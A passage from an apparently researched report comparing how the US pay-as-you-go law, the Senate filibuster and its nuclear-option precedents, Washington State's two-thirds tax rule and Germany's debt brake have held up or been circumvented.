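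Democrats used the threatened cuts as an argument against the tax law. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Trump's Big Ugly Law Triggers $536 Billion in Medicare Cuts* (2025) came out in August, months before the cuts were due. After making that argument, Democrats would have found it awkward to let the cuts happen.

The required cut can also exceed the money available to cut. The Congressional Budget Office's August 2025 report, *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21*, put the required cut at $415 billion. The later official figure was higher, partly because it covered one more year. Under the 4 per cent limit, Medicare could supply only $45 billion of the $415 billion. The other programmes open to cuts had about $120 billion, so even taking all of it would have brought the total to only about $165 billion.

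Past that ceiling, more borrowing does not increase the next year's cut. Laws that add about $825 billion in borrowing over five years produce a debit of $165 billion a year, which is enough to reach the ceiling. A Congress that borrows three times as much faces the same cut in the first year, though it may face more cuts later. At the end of 2024, the debit was $1.7 trillion, and only about $200 billion was available to cut.

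Congress does accept automatic cuts when they are smaller and it has planned for them. Under a different law, the Budget Control Act of 2011, cuts to mandatory spending have taken effect every year since 2013. Congress has even extended these cuts to help pay for other things, and an extension in 2019 counted as a saving of about $39 billion over ten years.

### Does the law still restrain anyone?

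The best argument for the act is that it works before bills reach a vote, as the Byrd rule does. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget says it has stopped many deficit-financed bills from coming up, but names none. Another argument relies on the earlier pay-as-you-go law, which lasted from 1990 to 2002. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The "Pay-As-You-Go" Budget Rule* credits that law with a key role in eliminating the deficit. But the law protected a budget deal that both parties had just accepted, so its success may owe as much to the deal as to the rule.

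Routine laws stay close to balance. The laws entered on the scorecards in 2024 produced a small net saving. That figure leaves out the excluded parts of seven laws. Those parts cost $9 billion over five years, but their net cost over ten years was close to zero. For example, the excluded part of one funding law of March 2024 cost $1.8 billion over five years but saved $16 million over ten.

The ten-year balance in those provisions is poor evidence that the act works. Drafters had exempted the provisions from the scorecards, so something else must have led them to look for offsets. The House and Senate each have their own pay-as-you-go rules, which apply before a bill passes, and waiving the Senate's takes 60 votes. Committees still look for offsets, and National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026) reports on one such search.

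The law shows little sign of restraining large bills, and the threat of cuts cannot deter lawmakers much if they expect to cancel them. A 2022 law on veterans' health care added $340 billion to the ten-year scorecard, and Congress later erased the balance. In May 2025, before the Senate voted on the reconciliation bill, the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of a Bill to Provide Reconciliation* (2025) set out the automatic cuts that such a bill would trigger, but Congress still passed the bill. By August, senior Republicans were signalling that Congress would waive the cuts before the end of the year, according to NYSPMA's *CBO Says PAYGO Cuts Likely Triggered* (2025), a medical association's newsletter.

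Lawmakers have continued to leave large bills unfunded. In July 2026 the House Budget Committee voted 20–14 for the outline of another reconciliation bill, worth $95 billion, with no offsets, according to the National Law Review's *McDermott+ Check-Up* (2026).

The act probably affects how leaders package legislation, because they have to find a second bill to carry the exemption and need minority votes to pass it. In principle, the minority could demand something in return, such as a smaller tax cut. But the Congressional Research Service attributes the absence of automatic cuts to exclusions and erased balances, and Congress has repeatedly cleared the debits without offsetting them.

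### Repair or repeal

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to revise, replace or repeal the act. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget wants to keep it and has proposed several repairs. One would have replaced the $1.7 trillion cut due in 2025 with cuts of about $170 billion a year for ten years, spread across nearly all spending and many tax breaks. This addresses the main defect, because a smaller penalty is easier to carry out. If lawmakers see a 1 per cent chance of a $165 billion cut, the expected cut is $1.65 billion. With an even chance of a $20 billion cut, the expected cut is $10 billion, about six times as much.

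The same group, the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, has since called for a "Super PAYGO" in *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. Congress would have to find two dollars of savings for every dollar of new cost, with stronger enforcement. Doubling the requirement would achieve little if Congress can still erase the balance in a funding bill, because a larger balance is no harder to erase.

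Critics on the left object to the law's aim as well as its design. The Progressive Caucus Center's *The Flawed Economics of PAYGO* (2020) points out that the House can drop its own pay-as-you-go rule by simple majority at the start of a new Congress, but ending the statute takes legislation. Repeal would change little for ordinary bills, since their sponsors can already exempt them, but it would matter more for reconciliation. A majority can now pass a tax cut with 51 votes but normally needs 60 to cancel the penalty. Without the act, the second vote would be unnecessary.

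## The Senate filibuster and rule changes by simple majority

The Byrd rule and the pay-as-you-go law both depend on the 60 votes normally needed to end debate in the Senate. A simple majority can lower that number. Since 2013, Democratic and Republican majorities have done so for nominations, but they have left the threshold for ordinary bills at 60 despite heavy pressure to lower it.

Cloture is the Senate's vote to end debate. Under Senate Rule XXII, it takes three-fifths of all senators, so 41 can stop a bill by withholding their votes. The threshold was two-thirds until the Senate lowered it in the 1970s, according to KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?*, a public radio report. Senators once had to keep talking to hold up a bill, but now they can just object.

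Nobody knows how many bills the filibuster has stopped. Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* explains that leaders often don't schedule a bill if they know 41 senators will vote against cloture. The PRO Act, a bill to strengthen unions, passed the House while Joe Biden was president, but Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, never brought it to a vote.

### Changing a 67-vote rule with 51 votes

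Ending debate on a formal change to the Senate's rules takes two-thirds of those voting, or 67 if every senator votes. The "nuclear option" avoids that threshold by changing how the Senate interprets a rule while leaving its text unchanged. A senator raises a point of order that contradicts the written rule, the presiding officer rejects it, and a simple majority overturns that ruling on appeal. The Senate's decision becomes a precedent that later presiding officers follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025).

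John Thune, the Republican majority leader, used this method on 11 September 2025 to let the Senate confirm nominees in groups. The vote records on CongressDocket and LegiPlex, two sites that track Congress, show the steps.

1. Thune sought cloture on a resolution to consider a list of nominees together. The vote was 52–47 in favour, short of 60.
2. The Senate agreed, 52–45, to reconsider that vote.
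3. Thune raised a point of order that the 2013 precedent on nominations applied, so a simple majority was enough for cloture.
4. The presiding officer ruled against him.
5. Thune appealed, and the Senate voted 53–45 to overturn the ruling.
6. The Senate voted on cloture again. This time the vote was 53–43, which was now enough.

Senators can usually debate an appeal at length, so opponents could filibuster it. But they cannot debate a cloture vote, and the Senate can decide an appeal connected with one immediately. That is why Thune first let the cloture motion fail and then reopened it.

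Rule XXII still requires three-fifths of senators to end debate. The nuclear option formally reinterprets the rule, but it has the same effect as changing it. In practice, 51 senators can therefore change the Senate's rules, although the formal threshold is 67.

### How one precedent led to another

| Date | Majority | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Democratic | A simple majority can end debate on any nomination except to the Supreme Court |
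| April 2017 | Republican | The same applies to Supreme Court nominations |
| April 2019 | Republican | After cloture, senators can debate most nominations for 2 hours instead of 30 |
| May 2025 | Republican | A simple majority can use a fast-track law to cancel California's emissions waiver |
| September 2025 | Republican | A simple majority can take up many executive nominees as a group |

Democrats left Supreme Court nominations out of the 2013 change, but that exception lasted less than four years. A Congressional Research Service (2025) report describes the 2017 vote that ended it as an extension of the earlier reinterpretation. In September 2025, Thune raised a point of order that cited the Democrats' 2013 precedent by date, and Republicans used that precedent to speed up the confirmation of President Trump's nominees.

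Each change also gave the majority a reason for the next. After 2013 the minority could no longer block most nominees, but it could still use up the Senate's time, and more nominations went through cloture. The 2019 change cut the maximum debate from 30 hours to two for the nominees it covered, so debate on 100 contested nominees could take 200 hours instead of 3,000. One senator could still prevent the Senate from considering nominees as a group, because that required unanimous consent. The 2025 change removed that veto, except for judges and cabinet-level posts.

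The Senate quickly used the change to confirm a first group of 48 nominees on 18 September. By 7 October it had confirmed 298 of Trump's civilian nominees, more than a third of them in the latest group, according to the office of the Senate Republican Leader (2025). The office justified the change as a response to "historic blanket obstruction" by Democrats.

The May 2025 change is the only one in the table that concerned legislation. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the Senate overturn recent federal regulations by simple majority. Republicans wanted to use it against a waiver that allowed California to set its own vehicle emission standards, but the parliamentarian had advised that the act did not cover the waiver. On 21 May the presiding officer put two points of order directly to the Senate, noting that it had not "previously considered" the questions they raised. The Senate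 can decide a question put to it this way by simple majority, without overturning a ruling. The majority won both votes, and the Senate went on to cancel the waiver.

Before those votes, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, accused Republicans of using the nuclear option to rewrite a law. In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2025), he said he could recall no earlier case in which the Senate had decided a legislative outcome by overruling the parliamentarian. He also warned that a future majority could use the same reading against leases, permits and licences, and that Democrats would do so. Republicans set aside the parliamentarian's advice without formally overturning a ruling. The 60-vote threshold for bills remains, but it now covers less.

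### Three failed attempts to lower the threshold for bills

In January 2022 Democrats held half the seats in the Senate, and a Democratic vice president could break ties. Schumer forced a vote on a rule change that would have made opponents of a voting rights bill keep talking on the floor. It failed with 48 votes because two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, sided with Republicans. Four months earlier, Brookings' *Filibuster Reform is Coming* (2021) had proposed a reconciliation-style exception for voting laws and said that pressure for reform was building.

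Manchin and Sinema may not have been the only doubters. *Dems' filibuster conundrum* (2022), an article from the week before the vote, describes a handful of Democrats who were still undecided. They all eventually voted yes, but this does not show that they would have done so if their votes had been decisive. Manchin and Sinema had opposed the change for months, so their colleagues could support it without expecting it to pass.

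During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, Trump pressed Senate Republicans to drop the filibuster and fund the government without Democratic votes. Cole recounts in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* that Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, refused, saying he would not support the same move by a Democratic majority. The Senate kept the filibuster, and the shutdown ended with a law that had Democratic support. McCormick has since said he might consider a change if the agenda were large enough.

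The longest campaign came in 2026, when Trump wanted the Senate to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to show identification and prove citizenship. The bill had passed the House but could not get 60 votes in the Senate. In March Trump demanded that Thune name the Republicans who were blocking the bill, and said they would "never be elected again". Thune replied that there were not 51 votes to end the filibuster, or even to make opponents hold the floor. In late July Trump demanded that the Senate stay in session until it passed the bill or ended the filibuster.

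Republicans had 53 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so four defections were enough to stop the change. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, complained that 25 or 30 colleagues shared his opposition but would not say so publicly, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Nobody can check his estimate without a vote. If he is right, Trump would have had to persuade around half of the Republican senators, and the few who spoke out were taking the blame for the rest.

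The campaign changed some senators' minds. Mike Lee of Utah was one of 61 senators who signed a letter in 2017 urging their leader to keep the filibuster for bills. By 2026 he was leading the effort to abolish it. John Cornyn of Texas endorsed abolition in March. But Thune, who had also signed the letter, did not change his position. In November the Republicans lost nine seats and their majority.

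### Expecting to lose power

Senators most often defend the filibuster by saying they will need it later. John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, wrote in July 2026 that if a party ended the filibuster, its agenda would not survive the next majority. Democrats make the same argument. In The Hill's *Harris's call for filibuster reform gets pushback from Democrats*, Jack Reed of Rhode Island warns that "what goes around comes around".

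A small calculation shows when this fear should be enough. Let G be what a majority would gain from the bills it could pass now without the filibuster, and L what it would lose from the bills its opponents could pass later. Let q be the chance that the opponents win enough power to pass those bills, and k the chance that they would keep the filibuster if the current majority did. If nobody restores the filibuster once it is gone, keeping it is worthwhile when

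q × k × L > G

Suppose L is twice G and q is 60 per cent. If k is 90 per cent, the left side is 1.08 times G, so the majority should keep the filibuster. If k is 80 per cent, the left side is 0.96 times G, so the majority should abolish it. A party that is almost certain it will lose power can therefore still abolish the rule if it thinks the other side will do so anyway.

Many conservatives made this argument. After the election, Townhall's *We All Know Dems Want to Nuke This Procedural Hurdle From Orbit* (2026) complained that Republicans had known Democrats would end the filibuster and should have ended it first. Curtis and Trump could agree on how likely their party was to lose and still disagree about whether Democrats would show restraint.

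Senators' changes of position suggest that they sincerely fear being in the minority. John Fetterman, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, campaigned in 2022 to eliminate the filibuster. By July 2026, after a year and a half in the minority, he called that position "horribly wrong". But fear cannot be the whole explanation, because senators should have had the same fear about nominations. Democrats lowered the threshold for nominations in 2013, and four years later Republicans used the precedent to confirm a Supreme Court justice by simple majority.

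Senate majorities may have lowered the threshold for nominations but not for bills because they gain more from it. The Senate can confirm a nominee without the House, so the president's party benefits from a lower threshold whenever it controls the Senate. A lower threshold for bills is worth much less if the other party controls the House, as it did in both 2013 and 2019, when the majority changed the rules on nominations. Judges also serve for life, whereas a later majority of 51 can repeal a law that passed with 51 votes. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, told The Hill that laws passed with 60 votes are more durable for this reason.

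### Individual leverage and the reconciliation outlet

Some senators may defend the filibuster because it gives them bargaining power, as it plainly does when they are in the minority. In early 2026, Democrats refused to fund immigration enforcement without new limits on how agents operate. In late March, Republicans made a concession when the Senate unanimously agreed to fund the rest of the Department of Homeland Security separately.

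Moderates in a narrow majority have a less clear incentive to keep the 60-vote rule. If bills had passed with 51 votes in 2022, Manchin and Sinema could have decided the fate of almost every Democratic bill. Under the 60-vote rule, Democrats also needed ten Republicans, so each moderate mattered less. The two senators still used their leverage to save the rule, perhaps because ending it would also have forced them to cast many more deciding votes on divisive bills.

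Reconciliation better explains where pressure to end the filibuster builds. The majority can already use reconciliation for tax cuts and much of its spending, so it gains less by ending the filibuster. When Democrats held up immigration funding in 2026, Republicans turned to reconciliation. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has suggested that her party also use it for some of its priorities in 2027, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (2026).

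Nominations cannot go through reconciliation, and their threshold fell. Election law cannot either, because the Byrd rule excludes policies whose budgetary effect is incidental. The attempts of 2022 and 2026 both concerned election bills, which fits the explanation that reconciliation relieves pressure on the filibuster. But both attempts failed, so reconciliation cannot be the reason the threshold survived in those cases. Reconciliation probably keeps fights over the filibuster rare, and once one starts, the outcome depends on whether a few senators in the majority refuse to support the change.

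### The democratic objection

A rule is not good just because it has lasted. Common Dreams' *After Blue Tsunami, It's Time for Democrats to Destroy the Senate Filibuster* argues that the Constitution names the few decisions that need a supermajority, such as ratifying treaties and overriding vetoes, and leaves ordinary laws to a simple majority. Voters also have trouble knowing whom to blame when the majority they elected cannot pass its programme.

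This objection is stronger because every state has two senators regardless of its population. In a 2024 report, Gréta Bedekovics of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calculated that senators from the 21 least populous states could block almost any bill while representing only 11 per cent of Americans. She also points out that senators have historically used the filibuster against civil rights bills. In 1957 Strom Thurmond, a segregationist senator from South Carolina, spoke for more than 24 hours against one.

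The 11 per cent figure is a worst case, since the smallest states do not all vote the same way. Abolishing the filibuster would not fix the imbalance, because a simple majority of senators can also represent a minority of the population. In that case, the filibuster may protect the larger group. Defenders of the filibuster have more difficulty answering the point about accountability. They reply that the 60-vote rule forces compromise, but a minority that expects to gain from the majority's failure has little reason to compromise. An opinion piece in the New Republic, *Why I'm Nervous as Hell That the Democrats Are Going to Screw*, predicts that three Republicans might support a popular Democratic bill in 2027, but a fourth would fear losing a primary.

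### Democrats' options in 2027

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, including two independents who sit with them. On 1 December 2026 they re-elected Schumer as leader by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wants to change the filibuster, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). Schumer has not committed himself, but said the caucus would soon discuss the question "at great length". The same day Thune warned Democrats that ending the filibuster would "permanently change the country", according to RedState's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026).

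Democrats can lose five votes and still use the nuclear option. They need 51 because Vice President Vance would break a tie for Republicans. According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), at least four caucus members publicly oppose outright abolition: Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. Social media posts collected by Townhall suggest that two incoming senators, Roy Cooper and Josh Turek, also oppose it. These posts are weak evidence, but if they are right, abolition has at most 50 votes, one short of the 51 needed.

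Narrower changes have more support. Turek favours a talking filibuster, and Van Hollen has suggested trying one on a bill to raise the minimum wage. Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage* cites the columnist Jamelle Bouie's objection that even the threat of a filibuster has killed many bills. Other Democrats would exempt particular kinds of legislation. Such an exemption could be hard to keep narrow. The 2013 rule change kept the 60-vote threshold for Supreme Court nominees, but the Senate dropped it as soon as a majority wanted to confirm a justice with fewer.

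A bipartisan plan would keep the 60-vote threshold but cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12 and let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. Its sponsors are Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January, according to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. They want a vote before Daines leaves. The plan follows the formal procedure for changing Senate rules, so it needs 67 votes. In the outgoing Senate, that would require all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and at least 20 Republicans.

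Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats will be 11 votes short of the two-thirds they would need in the Senate to override him. In Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, the political scientist Sarah Binder doubts that they will abolish the filibuster, because they would gain little now (G in the calculation above is small) and could help a future Republican majority. Another New Republic column, *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, argues that Democrats should act under a Republican president because the change would look less like a power grab. If Democrats keep the rule in 2027, that will therefore be weak evidence of what they would do in 2029 with the presidency and both chambers.

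## Two-thirds rules in Washington State and Germany

A simple majority of US senators could lower the 60-vote threshold for bills but has not done so. Washington State's two-thirds rule for tax increases was just as easy to lift, and legislators lifted it three times. Germany's limit on government borrowing is harder to change because it is in the constitution, which parliament can amend only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

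### A rule with a two-year lock

In 1993 Washington voters approved Initiative 601, which required a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature to raise state revenue. That meant 33 of 49 senators and 66 of 98 representatives. Voters endorsed the requirement again in 1998, 2007, 2010 and 2012.

A successful initiative of this kind becomes an ordinary statute, but for its first two years the legislature can amend it only by a two-thirds vote in each house. After that, a simple majority is enough. Lifting the tax rule in the first two years therefore took as many votes as raising taxes under it. Afterwards, 25 senators and 50 representatives could suspend the rule and then raise taxes.

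The legislature did this in 2002, 2005 and 2010. The votes below come from the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SB 6819* (2002), *Final Bill Report SSB 6078* (2005) and *Final Bill Report ESSB 6130* (2010).

| Suspension began | Senate | House | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | 26–23 | 50–46 | June 2003 |
| April 2005 | 25–21 | 50–43 | June 2007 |
| February 2010 | 26–22 | 51–47 | July 2011 |

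None of these votes came close to two-thirds, and in 2005 supporters had the minimum needed for a simple majority in each house. In approval-gate terms, the suspensions were temporary rule changes, because the legislature used its general power to amend statutes.

The 2002 law kept one restraint, allowing tax increases by simple majority only if spending stayed within a separate limit. The 2005 law loosened that limit for later years by tying its growth to personal income instead of population and inflation. But it also tightened the limit by extending it to five more funds.

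The legislature never repealed the two-thirds rule, and in 2006 it voted to end its own suspension of the rule a year early. In *Citizens' Guide to Initiative 1053*, Mercier (2010) complains that lawmakers suspended the rule whenever they wanted taxes while claiming to honour the voters' wishes. He worked for the Washington Policy Center, a think tank that campaigned for the rule. His complaint is fair, but that lawmakers suspended the rule rather than repealing it also suggests they expected voters to punish a repeal.

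### The 2010 suspension and the voters' answer

The rule was already back in force when voters re-enacted it in 2007 through Initiative 960. The initiative passed with 51.24 per cent of the vote and started a new two-year lock. In 2008 a tax bill won a simple majority in the state Senate, but the presiding officer ruled that it had failed. Lisa Brown, the Senate majority leader, asked the state Supreme Court to order him to send the bill to the House. The court declined in 2009, treating the dispute as political.

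Brown could also have sought a Senate vote to overturn the presiding officer's ruling. The Senate's rules required only a simple majority, much like the US Senate's nuclear option, and the two-year lock on amending the statute would not have prevented the vote.

By January 2010 the lock had expired and the state faced a $2.6 billion budget gap, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1053, Two-Thirds Legislative Vote Required to Raise Taxes Measure (2010)*. Democrats, who controlled the legislature, proposed suspending the two-thirds rule again. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6130* (2010) summarises the committee hearing. Supporters, many of them from health clinics, schools and charities, warned of deep cuts to services and argued that amending statutes in hard times was part of a legislature's job. Opponents replied that the rule already allowed tax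 increases if two-thirds of legislators or a majority of voters agreed.

The House passed the suspension on 17 February, the Senate accepted the House's version by 26–21 on 22 February, and the governor signed it two days later. An emergency clause brought it into force immediately and prevented opponents from forcing a referendum. The law also suspended another part of Initiative 960, a non-binding public vote on new taxes.

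Legislators then passed nearly $800 million in tax increases. Mercier concludes from the recorded votes that none would have passed under the two-thirds rule. The Seattle Times pointed out that the legislature had not raised taxes in 2009, when the rule was still in force. The timing suggests that the rule constrained lawmakers until they suspended it, though one year without a tax increase is weak evidence.

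In November voters approved Initiative 1053 with 63.75 per cent of the vote, about 12 points more than Initiative 960 had received but still short of two-thirds. Before the election Publicola, a Seattle news site, had asked whether supporters would want the initiative itself to need two-thirds. Initiative 1053 ended the suspension early and started a new two-year lock.

In 2011 the restored rule stopped a bill to end a tax break for large banks and spend the money on smaller classes in the first years of school. The House voted 52–42 for the bill, but it needed 66 votes. The legislature ended the tax break in 2012, but the same law created four new ones and provided nothing for smaller classes. The rule may have changed what lawmakers had to give up to end the banks' tax break.

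This example also illustrates one of the Democrats' main objections. Legislators could create a tax exemption by simple majority but needed two-thirds to remove one, because removing it counted as a tax increase. Such a rule tends to increase the number of exemptions over time, regardless of anyone's views on the overall level of tax.

### The court's ruling against a statutory supermajority

Legislators, taxpayers, and teachers' and education groups used the failed bank bill as a concrete case to challenge the two-thirds requirement in court. In February 2013 the state Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. FindLaw has the full opinion in *League of Education Voters v. State of Washington*.

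The case depended on a sentence in the state constitution under which no bill becomes law "unless" a majority of the members elected to each house vote for it. The state's lawyers read this as a minimum that a statute could raise. The court held that it was also a maximum, so a bill with a simple majority had to pass.

The majority noted that the constitution's framers had included seven supermajority requirements, all for special matters such as expelling a member or overriding a veto, and had left ordinary bills to a simple majority. It also reasoned that if a statute could demand two-thirds for taxes, another could demand 90 per cent for some other kind of bill and in effect prevent it from ever passing. The court also followed a 2007 Alaska ruling on similar wording.

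The dissenters objected mostly to the court hearing the case. The court had turned away three earlier challenges, and voters had repeatedly approved the rule. The dissenters also argued that the dispute was over, since the legislature had closed the banks' tax break in 2012. The majority answered that the 2012 law was substantially different and that the two-thirds rule had nullified the votes of legislators who supported the first bill.

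The dissenters reasonably objected to the court's change of position. But the majority's reading prevents an odd result, in which a simple majority of today's voters or legislators could, without amending the constitution, require a much larger majority of later ones.

After the court's decision, only a constitutional amendment could restore the rule. The Spokesman-Review's *Washington Supreme Court rejects tax initiative* explains that an amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then a simple majority of voters. The Republican-led coalition in the state Senate promised to oppose any tax increase that could not win two-thirds in that chamber, which preserved a version of the rule only as long as the coalition lasted.

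In 2015 Washington voters narrowly approved Initiative 1366, which would have cut the sales tax by one percentage point unless the legislature sent them a constitutional amendment requiring a two-thirds vote for tax increases. In February 2016 the Senate voted 26 to 23 for an amendment, seven votes short of the 33 it needed (Northwest News Network, *Two Thirds for Tax Hikes Constitutional Amendment Falls Short*, 2016). Three months later the state Supreme Court unanimously struck down the initiative because it combined two unrelated subjects (La Corte, *High court upholds lower court ruling voiding tax initiative*, 2016).

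In 2010, 26 senators were enough to suspend the two-thirds rule, but the same number could not put it in the constitution in 2016 because an amendment needed a supermajority. Supermajority requirements protect the existing rule, which after 2013 was a simple majority.

The non-binding votes on new taxes lasted longer, until the legislature abolished them in 2023. Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 960, Supermajority Approval for Tax Increases Measure (2007)* lists 38 of them from 2012 to 2021. In 28, most voters favored repealing the tax.

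### Germany's debt brake

Germany added its "debt brake" to the constitution in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35 per cent of national output a year. Before the pandemic this allowed just over €10 billion a year in new federal borrowing, according to taz's *Kommission zur Schuldenbremse*.

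An emergency clause allows more borrowing after a natural disaster or in an unusual emergency that the state cannot control and that seriously harms its finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, must approve the borrowing and adopt a repayment plan. A government with a stable majority can usually win that vote, so how far the clause limits borrowing depends heavily on how strictly courts interpret "emergency".

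The Bundestag used the clause for the pandemic budgets of 2020 and 2021 and again in 2022. At the end of 2021, €60 billion of the borrowing it had authorised for the pandemic remained unused. A new government under Olaf Scholz moved this borrowing authority into a climate fund for use in later years. Members of the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, challenged the transfer.

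In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the amended 2021 budget on three grounds. The government had not shown a sufficient link between the pandemic and the climate spending. Emergency borrowing also had to be used in the year for which parliament declared the emergency, so the government could not save it for later. And parliament had passed the amended budget only in 2022, after the budget year had ended.

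The ruling left shortfalls in several budgets. The government responded by asking the Bundestag to declare an emergency for 2023 as well, and the Bundestag agreed that December. The government was therefore able to use the clause again even though the court had stopped one use of it. In November 2024 Scholz's coalition collapsed after his finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused to suspend the debt brake for another year. Germany held an early election in February 2025.

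### A two-thirds vote before the new parliament met

Parliament can also amend the debt brake itself, which takes two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. In 2022, it amended the constitution to exempt a €100 billion fund for the armed forces from the debt brake.

The CDU/CSU won the 2025 election, and its leader, Friedrich Merz, prepared to govern with the Social Democrats (SPD). Both wanted to borrow far more for defence and infrastructure. But in the new Bundestag the far-right AfD and the Left would together hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block any amendment. Even with the Greens, the CDU/CSU and SPD would have 413 of 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds.

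The old Bundestag remained in office until the new one met on 25 March. On 18 March it passed the amendment by 513 votes to 207, with 489 needed, according to Naftemporiki's *Γερμανία*, a Greek newspaper report. TRT Global's *Германия снимает ограничения ради армии* says the vote was held then because the three parties would no longer have two-thirds a week later. The Bundesrat approved the amendment on 21 March.

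The amendment exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of national output from the debt brake and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over 12 years. It also let the states borrow a little. The Greens voted for it after securing €100 billion of the fund for climate policy. The 24-vote margin was much smaller than the number of Green members, so the amendment could not pass without them and they could ask for large concessions.

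The vote met the constitution's requirements, but it is fair to object to its timing. A two-thirds rule is meant to ensure broad support, and supporters held the vote in the old Bundestag, where they still had two-thirds, rather than in the one voters had just elected. But the old Bundestag's members had also been elected, and the court had refused requests to stop the session. Those who control the calendar can sometimes choose who votes, and a higher threshold does not fix that weakness.

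### Borrowing since the amendment

The new fund was supposed to pay for additional investment, but two economic institutes, ifo and IW, concluded separately that most of the money had replaced other spending. Reporter.gr's *Γερμανία* gives their estimates of the share not spent on additional investment as 95 and 86 per cent. Clemens Fuest, who heads ifo, said that only €1.3 billion of €23–24 billion in new loans went to investment in 2025 and that the rest covered other gaps in the budget.

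If a government moves an existing rail project from the regular budget into an exempt fund, it can spend the freed money on something else. Total borrowing then rises even though the rail project hasn't changed. An exclusion for one popular purpose can therefore loosen the limit on everything else, even when the excluded money goes only to approved projects.

In November 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee agreed a plan for €210.4 billion of new borrowing in 2027, according to *Germany set for near-record new borrowing in 2027 after difficult budget deal* (2026). The only higher figure was €215.4 billion in 2021, when the government relied on the emergency clause. The 2027 plan is about 20 times what the debt brake allowed in a normal year before the pandemic.

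The government had asked a commission of 15 politicians and academics to propose a lasting reform, but in July 2026 the commission ended with three rival plans. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *15 Experten, drei Empfehlungen* reports that a large majority agreed that a limit on the structural deficit is useful and that defence spending should eventually come back under it. No other proposal came near a two-thirds majority within the commission.

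Members close to the CDU/CSU wanted to keep the 0.35 per cent limits while total debt is above 60 per cent of national output, and to bring defence back under them between 2029 and 2035. Their proposal would remove over €100 billion a year of borrowing from a federal budget with about €400 billion in tax revenue. The SPD side wanted until 2040 to bring defence back under the limits. It also wanted to allow extra borrowing for investment, which would raise the combined limit for the federal government and the states to 1.5 per cent. The economists Philippa Sigl-Glöckner and Isabella Weber proposed following the more flexible European Union rules and making full employment a further test.

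The commission also considered new rules for returning to normal limits after an emergency, according to *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse*, a news agency report from June. But any amendment now needs votes from the AfD or the Left, so the two-thirds requirement that once protected the debt brake also protects the exemptions from it. A government can borrow less than the exemptions allow, but it cannot easily stop its successors from using them.

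### What a place in the constitution adds

The share of time a rule was suspended is a poor guide to how well it held. Washington's three suspensions lasted about 39 months in total, or 18 per cent of the time from July 1995, when the rule began to apply, to the 2013 ruling. Germany used its emergency clause for four of the nine budget years from 2016 to 2024, or 44 per cent. Washington's statute was suspended for a smaller share of the time, but legislators could suspend it whenever they had a simple majority, so it was often in force only because they did not want to lift it.

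The 2023 judgment is the stronger evidence for constitutional entrenchment. A budget is a law, and a later law can normally override an earlier one, as Congress showed when it erased balances under its pay-as-you-go act. Because the debt brake was in the constitution, a court could annul the budget law. If the debt brake had been an ordinary statute, the German government could have exempted the €60 billion by adding a sentence to the budget.

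Washington's legislators gave a reason for suspending the two-thirds rule in 2010, though they did not need one. A parallel bill (Washington State Legislature, 2010) referred to an "unprecedented economic crisis", but nobody had to show that the tax increases were connected to it. In Germany, the government lost partly because it had not proven such a connection.

Constitutions also differ in how hard they are to change. California's constitution required a two-thirds vote of the legislature to pass a budget or raise taxes. But the state's voters can amend the constitution by simple majority, as they did for school bonds in 2000, and in November 2010 they removed the two-thirds requirement for budgets while keeping it for taxes. A constitutional rule that a simple majority of voters can repeal may be easier to remove than a statute that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal.

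Entrenchment does not account for all of the difference between Washington and Germany. The German court enforced a borrowing limit that was in the national constitution, while the Washington court struck down a voting rule because it was not in the state constitution. Germany's centrist parties together held two-thirds of the seats until 2025, while Washington's Democrats were a few seats short of that share in 2010. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also put pressure on Germany that Washington's rule never faced. Two cases are too few to separate these causes or show how often entrenched rules survive.

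### Evidence from other states

A comparison of many states can at least test whether supermajority rules affect taxes. *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases* (Knight, 2000) compares US states with and without these rules. A simple comparison could mislead in either direction. Voters who dislike taxes may adopt a rule and also elect legislators who keep taxes low, which would make the rule look more effective than it is. Or voters may adopt a rule because their legislature keeps raising taxes, which would make it look ineffective.

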